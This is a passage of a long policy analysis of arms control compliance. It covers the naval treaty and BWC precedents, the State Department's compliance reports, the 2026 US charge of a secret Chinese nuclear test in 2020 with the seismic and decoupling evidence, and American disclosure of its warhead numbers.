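R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American free-market think tank, uses one open withdrawal and one hidden violation to warn against formal agreements between great powers. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked, leaving the others with navies planned around limits it no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. R Street argues that both agreements failed because compliance was hard to verify and countries lost little by defecting.

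The Japanese case does not fit that explanation. Battleships are hard to hide, and Japan did not leave because verification was difficult. Nor did the treaty continue to restrict the other parties after Japan left. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France agreed on looser limits, with a clause that let them build bigger ships if Japan did, and they used that clause in 1938.

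R Street has a better point about how long it takes to recover from years of compliance. The treaty had also barred the United States from fortifying Guam and the Philippines, and both were poorly defended when Japan attacked in December 1941. But Congress was also responsible for this weakness, since the ban had lapsed almost five years earlier and the House of Representatives refused in 1939 to pay for harbour improvements at Guam.

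A forecaster in 1933 could have predicted the withdrawal. That March, Japan had announced that it would leave the League of Nations, whose members had condemned its occupation of Manchuria. This was good evidence that Japan would not stay in other agreements that obstructed its plans in Asia. It was much weaker evidence about whether Japan would cheat. Japan's record on cheating was mildly bad, since several of its heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by about a tenth and it did not admit this to its partners.

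The Soviet case fits R Street's explanation much better, since the BWC had no inspectors and laboratories are easy to disguise. But the commentary overstates how much the treaty disadvantaged the United States, which had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969. Washington mainly lost the warning that would have prompted it to prepare vaccines and other defences. Two years' notice, like Japan gave before leaving the naval treaty, would have been very useful for that, though inspectors would not have kept Japan in the treaty.

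### Leaving because the other side cheated

The United States cited Russia's violation as its reason for leaving the INF Treaty. If such an accusation is true, leaving is little evidence that the state is unreliable. It shows that the state will not tolerate cheating, which should not worry a partner that intends to comply and may deter one that does not. If the accusation is false, leaving is worse than an ordinary withdrawal, because the state has also lied about its reasons.

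Russia very probably did violate the INF Treaty, as the United States alleged, so the American exit should count less against the United States than its other withdrawals. It should still count somewhat, because Washington also wanted missiles to counter China and might have left even if Russia had complied. The exit from the Iran deal should count most, since Iran was complying with it.

Governments did not always judge the INF exit this way. NATO formally backed it, but according to Eurasia Group's *The end of a US-Russia arms treaty spells long-term trouble*, European leaders took it as one more sign that they could not depend on the United States. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) dismissed the American reasons as "contrived pretexts", a charge that looks much less convincing now that Ukraine appears to have recovered pieces of the missile. Before that evidence appeared, a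 government's view of the exit depended largely on whether it believed Washington.

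## Who decides that a state has complied

Much of what people believe about Chinese and Russian compliance comes from a single document, the annual compliance report that the US State Department writes for Congress. The American government is a party to the treaties in question, competes with the states it criticises most, and also judges its own compliance. Journalists and think tanks still often quote the report as if an independent inspector had written it.

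### How the State Department writes its report

The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the president to send the report to six congressional committees by 15 April each year. The secretary of state must prepare it with the agreement of the director of national intelligence and in consultation with the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The intelligence agencies supply most of the evidence, and the State Department's arms control bureau interprets it. The main text is public, but some findings may appear only in annexes classified secret or top secret.

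The newest public edition is dated April 2025 and covers 2024. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December, nearly eight months after the deadline, though the administration may have sent one to Congress without publishing it. When a president misses the deadline, the law requires the director of national intelligence to send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. DiNanno (2026) told senators in March that the department had recently reorganised its arms control offices. That might explain a delay, but this is a guess.

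The department uses "violation" only when it has determined that a state broke a legally binding agreement. If it has reason to think that a state may have done so, but the facts or the law remain uncertain, it records a "compliance concern". For promises that are not legally binding, such as China's moratorium on nuclear tests, the equivalent terms are "non-adherence" and "adherence concern".

Readers, even specialists, often miss the difference between a compliance concern and a finding of noncompliance. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021), published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, opens its account of the State Department's 2021 compliance report by saying that Russia, China and Iran were "failing to fully comply" with treaties. For China, the department had listed only concerns.

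The law also requires that once the department has raised a significant question, later editions keep discussing it until it is resolved and the department has told Congress how. The same charge can therefore appear for many years without new evidence, and a reader who counts appearances will think the case is stronger than it is.

### The entries on Chinese nuclear testing

Since 2019 the department has recorded concerns about China's nuclear testing, its biological and chemical research and its missile exports. In August 2019 it wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). "Experiments" could mean subcritical work, which the test ban allows and the United States also conducts, so the department was not necessarily alleging secret explosions.

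The department's 2020 compliance report used stronger language on China, Iran and Russia than before, according to *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020). The department now had concerns about whether China was keeping to the zero-yield standard, and it pointed to heavy activity at Lop Nur, China's test site. It also complained that Beijing was blocking data from monitoring sensors, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. A spokeswoman for the test ban organisation told the Wall Street Journal that spring that data from China's stations had arrived without interruption since August 2019, after a gap that began in 2018.

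None of this was evidence of an explosion. Satellites can show digging at a test site, but not whether it is for a forbidden test or a permitted experiment, and the United States is also active at its own site in Nevada. The gap in the data was more suspicious, although states are not required to send data until the treaty enters into force.

After that, the public wording became milder. In its 2024 and 2025 editions, the U.S. State Department identified no new issues but said it was still concerned because of the issues it had raised before and China's lack of transparency.

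In February 2026, American officials said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one in June 2020. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. The department had published five annual editions since the alleged test without making that accusation, and The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that even the latest, from April 2025, did not mention it. The officials may have relied on something from a classified annex, or analysts may have re-examined old data. The most serious American charge against China came in a speech, which does not legally need the intelligence director's agreement. The public evidence for the charge was a faint seismic signal.

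### The entries on biological and chemical weapons

The department has two long-standing concerns about China and the BWC: whether China got rid of an old weapons programme, and what its military laboratories are doing now.

In 2020 the United States said that it did "not have sufficient information" to determine whether China had eliminated its old biological weapons programme, according to The Dispatch (2020), and the 2025 edition of the US report has almost the same sentence. The department believes that the programme ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s and reportedly turned anthrax, plague, ricin and several other agents into weapons. China has never declared such a programme in the annual reports that BWC members exchange.

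If the American dates are right, China ran an offensive programme for several years after it joined the convention in 1984. That would be a plain violation, yet the department oddly treats it only as a concern. It may not fully trust its own dates. In 2022 it said the offensive work had continued until 1987, according to The Washington Times (2022), and the later editions are vaguer. The programme's age does not explain the label, because the department still finds in its 2025 edition that North Korea was violating the NPT in 2003.

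The 2025 edition also places some of the production "prior to China signing the BWC in 1972". The People's Republic did not sign then; it acceded in November 1984, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) records, and the same American entry gives 1984 as the year China became a party. The government in Taiwan signed in 1972, which may explain the mistake. The error is small, but it reduces confidence in the entry, which depends heavily on dates.

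The wording on current research has changed much more. In 2021 the department was concerned about "activities with dual-use applications", a phrase that a bill in the U.S. Congress later quoted. Dual-use research, which includes much of microbiology, has both peaceful and military uses. In 2024 the department was concerned about activities with potential biological weapons applications, "including possible development of toxins for military purposes". According to The Washington Times (2024), this was the first time it had raised research on marine toxins, which are poisons from sea creatures.

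This was the clearest hardening in the biological entry, and the U.S. State Department published almost nothing to support it. It said that Chinese military institutions were doing the research and that China had left it out of its annual BWC reports, but did not name a laboratory or describe an experiment. A year later the department softened the wording, again without explanation. In the 2025 edition's finding, China "previously engaged" in such activities, and "possible development" of toxins has become "research". Yet further down the same entry, the department says that Chinese military medical institutions were doing this kind of work in 2024. An outsider cannot tell whether American analysts became less worried or the department only edited the text.

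The 2025 edition also says that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. Many other countries could do the same, and this capability does not help anyone judge whether China has broken the convention.

The department's complaint that China is unwilling to discuss the subject is stronger. According to The Washington Times (2021), Chinese officials missed a video meeting on biological weapons in 2020, citing technical problems, and this was the first time in four years that Beijing had refused such talks. They refused again the following year. But the two governments discussed compliance in Washington in November 2023.

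The chemical findings are in a separate report, which the Senate required when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. The concern there is Chinese research on toxins and on "pharmaceutical-based agents", drugs such as strong sedatives that could incapacitate people. According to The Washington Times (2025), Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's top arms control official, raised it in November 2024 at a conference of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. She too spoke of "compliance concerns" without alleging a violation.

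### The missing entry on missile exports

China does not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier countries that restrict missile exports, but in November 2000 it promised not to help other states build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The department used to report on China's missile exports. According to Rosa Hernández and Quinn, the 2022 edition of its report mentioned that the United States had sanctioned three entities in China over supplies that could help the missile programmes of Iran, North Korea and Syria.

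A missing entry in the U.S. State Department's report is weak evidence of good behaviour. The 2023 edition still had an entry on China's missile exports, but the next two did not. The problem had not been solved, since the United States sanctioned a Chinese research institute in September 2024 for helping Pakistan's missile programme. Under the rule about unresolved questions, the entry should have stayed. The department may have moved it to a classified annex, or it may have decided that the rule does not cover a promise that was never legally binding.

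### How the report grades the United States

The law requires the department to assess American compliance too, and to list the "substantive questions" that came up during the year and any corrective action.

In the 2025 edition the department found the United States "in compliance with all of its obligations". It added that when other countries had formally raised "a legitimate compliance concern", the United States had reviewed the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". A review meant to confirm compliance is a weak check, and Washington decides which concerns are legitimate. The public text does not list the questions other countries raised. For example, the American self-assessment does not mention Russia's complaint about converted submarine tubes under New START, though it may be in an annex.

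The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test of this self-assessment. The United States had to destroy its chemical weapons by 29 April 2012, after an extension, but did not finish until 7 July 2023. The U.S. State Department wrote in 2024 that the United States had complied with all its obligations in 2023, although it still held chemical weapons for the first half of that year. Washington can point out that the convention's members agreed in 2011, over Iran's objection, that states that missed the deadline should continue destroying their weapons under extra reporting, and that OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. Nobody seriously suspected the United States of keeping the weapons for use. But if China had missed a treaty deadline by 11 years, the department would hardly have written that it was in full compliance.

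The law sets a narrower test for the United States than for other countries. It covers American compliance with "agreements", but other countries' compliance with "agreements or commitments", a phrase that includes promises with no legal force. In its April 2019 report, the U.S. State Department went further than the law requires and set out to assess American adherence to "related commitments" as well. By 2023 the department had dropped commitments from its assessment of the United States but kept them in its assessment of other countries.

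In 2025 the department found that North Korea was not adhering to a political commitment, the joint statement that its leader and President Trump signed in Singapore in 2018. But the American self-assessment does not mention that the United States abandoned a political commitment of its own a month before the Singapore summit, when it left the Iran nuclear deal.

### Complaints about the report

People on both sides of American politics have criticized the report. Under President Obama, the complaints came from the right. In *Annual Compliance Report*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Dodge (2012) called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand a more thorough analysis. Nine days later, they added in *The Folly of the State Department's Assessment of U.S. Arms Control Compliance* (2012) that the report was not an objective assessment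 of American or foreign compliance.

Under President Trump, the complaints came from supporters of arms control. In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argued that the department was blaming other countries while offering little evidence. It noted that the administration was meanwhile leaving the Open Skies Treaty and hinting that it might resume nuclear testing.

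Heritage is right that the findings are ambiguous, but some of the ambiguity reflects real uncertainty. If the intelligence agencies do not know whether China destroyed its old germ weapons, a firmer finding would be misleading. The complaint about thin evidence is fair for the entries on Chinese nuclear testing and toxins, but it does not show that the charges are false. The State Department published very little about Russia's 9M729 missile when it first accused Moscow in 2014, and that accusation has held up well. Its 1982 "yellow rain" charge has not held up well, even though the department published far more about it.

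Moscow and Beijing mainly object that the United States leaves out its own failings. Russia complained in 2021 that Washington was hiding its own imperfect compliance, according to Bugos and Masterson. In 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, accused the United States of "posturing as a judge or referee" and presenting itself as a model, The Dispatch reported. Both governments also bring up the treaties Washington has left.

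Leaving a treaty lawfully is not a compliance matter. The law limits the report to agreements in which the United States takes part, and a state that has left a treaty no longer has obligations under it to break. But this means that nobody can use the report to compare how reliable the two countries are. It does not count the ABM, INF and Open Skies withdrawals against the United States, however much they worried other countries. This reasoning also does not cover the Iran deal, which was never a treaty.

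### Who else keeps score

Other organisations and governments judge compliance too, but most of them see less than the State Department does or cover fewer treaties.

| Scorer | What it judges | What it can see | Likely bias | Can it find a violation by the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | All arms control agreements in which the United States takes part | American intelligence, inspections and diplomatic reports | Judges rivals, and judges itself | Yes, but it reports full compliance |
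| Test ban organisation (CTBTO) | Nothing; it collects data and passes them to states | A worldwide sensor network, but no inspections yet | Little | No |
| OPCW | Chemical weapons declarations, destruction and use | Declared sites, and almost any other site if a member demands it | Members vote with their allies | Yes, by a vote of its members |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Whether states keep their safeguards agreements | In NPT members without nuclear weapons, all the nuclear material they must declare; in the five nuclear powers, only the civilian sites they offer | Board members vote with their allies | Only on the civilian sites that the United States offers |
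| Arms Control Association | How well states meet disarmament standards | Public information | Campaigns for treaties | It can give a bad grade, with no legal effect |
| Russian and Chinese foreign ministries | Whatever they choose | Their own intelligence | Rivals of the United States | They can accuse, with no legal effect |

The OPCW has the strongest powers of these. Its investigators have blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks, and in 2021 its members took away Syria's vote. China could demand an inspection of almost any site in the United States, and the members could then decide that Washington had broken the convention. A 1998 American law makes this less likely because it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The organisation also depends on its members for funding, which *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) was still calling for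 in September.

The IAEA's board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. It has no authority over American or Chinese warheads. The parts of the American report on Iran and Syria are easier to check because the State Department relies heavily on IAEA findings for them. There is no inspector's report on China's laboratories and test site to compare with the American one.

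The test ban organisation collects data but does not accuse states of violations. Liang reports that when Washington made its charge about June 2020, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said its data alone could not establish what had happened. Even if the treaty were in force, the organisation's staff would supply the facts and the member states would decide what they meant.

The Arms Control Association's report cards, including one published in 2016, give letter grades to the nuclear-armed states, among them the United States and China. The association grades states against what it thinks they should do, so it can mark a government down for lawfully leaving a treaty or for never ratifying one. It cannot discover secret violations.

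Russia's foreign ministry published its own list of alleged American violations in August 2010. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, criticises a "certain country" for withdrawing from treaties, which the American report leaves out. But it is also China's account of how well it carries out the NPT, so Beijing is assessing its own compliance, just as Washington does.

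The BWC has no organisation that could rule on whether a state has complied. A member can complain to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China all have vetoes. Russia tried this in 2022, when it alleged that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Russia's evidence was poor, but the United States could have vetoed an investigation even if the evidence had been strong, and China could do the same if it were accused.

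Courts have not settled whether states have complied. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. The court could take up only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, which had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and it dismissed those in 2016 without deciding whether any of the three had breached its obligations. The cases against the United States and China never began because neither country had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

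## The accusation that China tested a nuclear device in 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020. If true, this would change China's record more than any other current charge. China has said since 1996 that it observes a moratorium on testing, and it has publicly accepted that a test would breach its duty as a signatory of the test ban treaty. Most complaints about its record concern things it has declined to do, such as ratifying that treaty or publishing a warhead count. A secret test would be closer to Russia's hidden treaty violation with the 9M729 missile. It would be a less serious breach legally, because the test ban is not in force and the moratorium was never binding, but that would do little to reassure a partner worried about secret cheating.

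### What American officials said

Thomas DiNanno of the State Department made the accusation in Geneva on 6 February, the day after New START expired. He said China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" of TNT. He also said the Chinese military knew these tests broke its commitments and hid them by "decoupling", setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock.

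Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details on 17 February. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Six days later he made the weaker claim that it was "a probable explosion" and put the yield at 10 tons if it was nuclear or five if it was conventional, as AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported. Both figures assume that the explosive was packed tightly in hard rock.

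In March the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration went further than either of them, saying China appeared to be "doing testing in the hundreds of tons of yield", according to Axios' *China's nuke tests "are not small," NNSA boss says* (2026). DiNanno had spoken only of preparations for tests that large.

China called the charge "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own testing. Liang reports that DiNanno brought up President Trump's announcement on testing immediately before he described the alleged Chinese tests, which makes China's suspicion understandable. The charge could still be true even if Washington had a self-serving reason to publicise it.

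### What the instruments recorded

*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), issued on the day of the accusation, says the test ban organisation's network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. The organisation said it had seen nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion in June 2020. This did not clear China, since a 10-ton explosion would be a fiftieth of that threshold.

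On 17 February Floyd (2026) added that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Washington gave, but that they were too faint to establish a cause. The estimated positions he published are nearly 60 kilometres apart, and both are roughly 100 kilometres or more from the tunnels and shafts that China used for its acknowledged underground tests. With signals this faint the positions could be badly wrong, so the distances are only weak evidence in China's favour. The second event is still a problem for the American account, because Yeaw described one explosion.

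NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found a small signal from the region at the same time. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake, which is a slip along a fault, usually produces strong shear waves as well. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR had only one good station to work with, and an earthquake can look the same from a single direction. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence".

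Natural earthquakes also occur near Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 earthquake close to the test site resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. Such comparisons rely on recordings of China's old tests. Two specialists at an American weapons laboratory's research centre wrote in 2020 that recordings like these might let the network detect explosions of a few tons at known test sites, far below the 500 tons it is meant to detect worldwide. However, the 2020 event had a magnitude of 2.75, and a magnitude 4.8 earthquake moves the ground about 100 times as much, so the comparison is much harder for the 2020 event.

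*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found no conclusive evidence for or against a test in satellite pictures of the site. CSIS also searched earthquake databases and found no event at the site that day, only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away. The lack of a recorded event is weak evidence against a test, because public catalogues often miss events as small as magnitude 2.75 in remote places.

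Even if the event was an explosion, seismic waves cannot show whether it was nuclear, and five tons of conventional explosive would have produced much the same signal. China has been digging at Lop Nur for years, which involves blasting. Yeaw answered that the signal looked like a single shot, whereas miners normally fire a series of charges. That makes ordinary mining less likely, but it does not exclude one large conventional charge, like the one the United States set off in Nevada in September 2026. The United States added radioactive tracers to its charge and wanted in particular to get better at detecting decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

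### How a cavity hides an explosion

When a device goes off in close contact with rock, the rock takes the full force of the shock and carries it away as seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy goes into heating and compressing the gas inside, and the walls receive a much gentler push. From far away the explosion then looks smaller than it was. Seismologists express the difference as a reduction factor:

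real yield = apparent yield × reduction factor

The highest factor on record is 70, from a 1966 American test of a little under 400 tons in a Mississippi salt dome. The test took place in a cavity about 34 metres across, left by an earlier, larger nuclear explosion. In a 2012 report, the National Academies of Sciences expected lower factors in hard rock, between 20 and 40. China's earlier underground tests were in granite and other rock, so the lower range is the relevant one.

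| How the device was placed | Reduction factor | Real yield behind a 10-ton signal | What a test of that size could be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | 1 | 10 tons | Safety tests, simple low-yield devices |
| In a cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons | Better warhead designs, trials of compact weapons |
| In a cavity in salt, at the best recorded factor | 70 | 700 tons | The same |

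The last column also follows the National Academies' report. A fully decoupled test in hard rock would therefore have had a real yield of 200 to 400 tons, which agrees well with DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any faint signal multiplied by 20 or 40 gives a number in the hundreds, and nothing in the seismic record shows whether there was a cavity. The 10-ton starting figure is also uncertain, since an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change it by a factor of two or more.

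Yeaw's figure of 10 tons applies only if China did not decouple the test, but DiNanno said that it did. If both men were describing the same explosion, its yield was well above 10 tons. Yeaw stated his assumption, but many news reports repeated the number without it.

Decoupling a test of this size is possible but difficult. The engineers would have to dig a cavity deep underground, about as wide as the one in Mississippi, and dispose of the rock without anything odd showing up in satellite images. They could not know in advance how much of the signal the cavity would absorb, and the National Academies called this uncertainty "a difficult technical challenge". Radioactive gas might also leak.

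A much smaller experiment would not need a cavity. The director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2019 that China was using "explosive containment chambers" at Lop Nur. The Soviet Union used steel vessels of this kind, which could hold explosions of up to 50 kilograms of TNT. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, accepts that no such vessel could contain hundreds of tons, though he thinks a large one inside a cavity might muffle the signal further. The chambers are evidence that China does small experiments, which the test ban permits as long as they stay subcritical, but they are poor evidence of an explosion thousands of times larger.

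### Whether a small test would be cheating

The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis points out that the test ban treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and thinks that China and Russia may read it as permitting small chain reactions, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). In 2019, however, a group of senior advisers to the test ban organisation stated that all signatories share the zero-yield reading, under which the treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, however small (CTBTO (2019)). But the intelligence director who mentioned the chambers also said that China had joined Russia in weakening a joint statement that would have confirmed this reading. If he was right, the five nuclear powers agree less about what the treaty forbids than the advisers believed.

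How badly the charge would damage China depends on the size of the explosion. If Chinese scientists set off a chain reaction equal to a few kilograms of TNT, believing the treaty allowed it, the dispute would be about what the treaty means. No reasonable reading of the treaty would allow an explosion equal to 200 tons.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment offers a relatively innocent explanation for the larger yields, which is that a safety test failed. Designers check that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if one part of its conventional explosive goes off by accident, and a warhead that failed this check could yield a few hundred tons. Alternatively, China might want new warheads for its hypersonic missiles. A failed safety test would be less threatening, but it would still be a breach, and a deliberate one if China hid it.

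### Why nobody can inspect the site

Inspectors have no right to enter China until the test ban is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Even if the treaty had been in force, an inspection might have been difficult. Its protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction, so one inspection could not have covered both positions Floyd published. The inspectors would also have needed to arrive soon after the event, because one of the gases they look for, argon-37, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years later. Debris in the rock lasts far longer, but inspectors would have to drill in the right place to find it.

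In 2020 Washington complained about a gap in data from China's monitoring stations. According to the test ban organisation, the gap had ended in August 2019, so it does not explain the poor evidence for June 2020.

### The talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed the accusation privately during 2026, on the sidelines of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) says the *Wall Street Journal* revealed this as Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. The Americans pressed for an answer about secret tests, and the Chinese denied conducting any. According to the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva's summary of the *Journal*'s report, the two sides agreed to meet again in October and were discussing ways to reduce risks and verify conduct rather than an agreement to limit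 weapons.

On 6 October Atwood and Winkie reported the proposal for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), China raised the idea first, and the officials discussed American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The Chinese news site Guancha added that they had also discussed test sites, but that the contacts were informal and Reuters could not verify the story. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that, according to an American official, Trump and Xi had not discussed the visits when they met.

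Three days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the visits. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that "the relevant report is not true" and said nothing more (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2026*, 2026). She may have meant that no talks took place, or only that China had not proposed the visits. Neither government seems to have announced a visit since, although in November both promised, together with Russia, to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks.

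The idea is more plausible than her denial suggests. According to a history published by AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association, the Chinese nuclear physicist Yang Fujia once arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur. The visitors gathered information on the depth of the test tunnels and the rock around them. China now shows foreigners less sensitive sites. In March 2026, it took diplomats from almost 20 countries to a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing.

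### How far the evidence should move a judge

The best argument for believing the charge is that American officials seem to know more than they have published. Ford, who once held DiNanno's job and worked with both him and Yeaw, finds the claims "highly credible". He argues that they could not have learned from seismic data that China was preparing for larger tests, so they must have other intelligence. He also notes that the State Department drafted its 2020 concerns about Lop Nur before 22 June, with more detail in a secret annex. The suspicion therefore predates Trump's wish to resume testing. Ford is hardly neutral, though, because he has argued since at least 2024 that the United States should carry out small nuclear tests.

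How strongly the signal supports the accusation depends largely on whether the Americans had intelligence about the date before they found it, and nobody has said publicly whether they did. If a source had told them to look at 22 June 2020, and they then found an explosion-like signal at Lop Nur on that day, the match would be impressive. If analysts instead searched years of recordings for something suspicious, they were likely to find a faint event that looked a bit like an explosion, whether or not China had tested.

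As an illustration, suppose that before 2026 an observer saw a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that China had secretly carried out at least one nuclear explosion since 1996. Suppose also that the public evidence, including the officials' statements, is three times as likely to exist if China tested than if it did not. The odds then become 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. Someone who trusts the agencies as much as Ford does might say ten times as likely, which gives about 71 percent.

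Three seems a better estimate than ten, because the signal comes mainly from one station, five annual compliance reports did not include the accusation, and the officials who made it work for a president who wants to test. American intelligence was right about Russia's missile but wrong for years about the size of Soviet nuclear tests. On these numbers, the accusation is slightly more likely to be false than true. A test of hundreds of tons is even less likely, because it would also require the cavity. A forecaster should therefore give some weight to secret violation when judging China's record, but much less than Russia's confirmed cases deserve.

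China could do the most to settle the matter, and with little effort. Its seismologists run stations in Xinjiang much closer to Lop Nur than the one in Kazakhstan, and their recordings could establish the depth of the event. An event several kilometres down could not be a test, because nobody digs tunnels that deep. Weitz suggests in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* that Beijing invite an international team that includes Americans, though he thinks this unlikely. The team would have to choose which tunnels to inspect and take rock samples, since a guided tour could easily miss a six-year-old cavity. The United States could help by showing its other intelligence to governments that have no interest in a return to testing.

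For monitoring future tests, instruments at Lop Nur and in Nevada would be more useful than visits. Joint measurements settled the American charges about the size of Soviet tests, and seismometers near the tunnels at both sites could detect explosions far too small for a station 720 kilometres away to pick up. If China refuses the instruments, that should count only slightly against it, because any military has ordinary reasons to keep a rival's instruments away from its weapons.

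## Stockpile disclosure and China's missile silos

China does not publish the size of its nuclear stockpile, and no treaty requires it to. Openness is separate from compliance. Russia gave the United States detailed data under New START in the same years that it secretly deployed the 9M729 missile, and a government that publishes nothing may still keep all its promises. American officials nevertheless hold this secrecy against China, usually contrasting it with their own country's openness, which is more recent and less consistent than they suggest.

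### What the United States has disclosed

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the government kept the totals secret throughout the build-up. According to NNSA, it did not release even the pre-1962 figures until December 1993. The Federation of American Scientists' *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified* records that no government disclosed the current size of its arsenal until May 2010, when the Obama administration announced that the United States had held 5,113 warheads the previous September. That was 84 percent below the 1967 peak.

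Washington is therefore asking China to publish its warhead total during a build-up, which the United States never did during its own. However, Congress had to fund American missiles and bombers, so the public and the Soviet Union had a good idea of how many there were, even without knowing the number of warheads. China publishes no official data on its nuclear forces, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

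American disclosure since 2010 has also been patchy.

| End of fiscal year | Warheads in the stockpile | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5,113 | Announced it in May 2010 |
| 2017 | 3,822 | Announced it in March 2018 |
| 2018 | 3,785 | Refused in April 2019, released it later |
| 2020 | 3,750 | Refused at first, released it in October 2021 |
| 2021 | 3,713 | Refused in 2023, released it in July 2024 |
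| 2022 | 3,768 | Refused in 2023, released it in July 2024 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | Refused in February 2024, released it that July |

The first Trump administration stopped disclosing the size of the American nuclear stockpile. Aftergood (2019) called this refusal the first in years in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*. The Biden administration resumed disclosure in 2021, then withheld the next totals until 2024 while urging other countries to be open. On 6 June 2023, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament had to use a figure from 2020 when he spoke at a session on nuclear transparency. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*, his government refused to release the 2022 total that same day.

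The withheld numbers turned out to be unremarkable. The US stockpile rose by 55 warheads in 2022, and the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* attributes such small changes to warheads moving in and out for maintenance. But a suspicious Chinese planner couldn't have known that while the numbers were withheld.

Washington has no standing rule on disclosure. The Energy Department has said only that it will consider each year's figure case by case. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, write that publication depends largely on "the whims of the administration in power", and in February 2026 the figure for September 2023 was still the newest they had. (Britain in 2021 and France in early 2026 also announced that they would stop publishing figures they had given before.)

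The United States remains the most open of the nuclear powers, even in years when it withholds the size of its stockpile. It publishes detailed budgets and maintenance plans for its weapons, which congressional auditors and journalists criticise. This information helped the Federation of American Scientists estimate the 2023 stockpile at 3,708 warheads, only 40 below the official count. Its estimate of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement was about a third too low, at 1,336 against an official figure of about 2,000. Outside estimates for China deserve a wide margin of error, because China discloses less than the United States.

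### What Russia disclosed under New START

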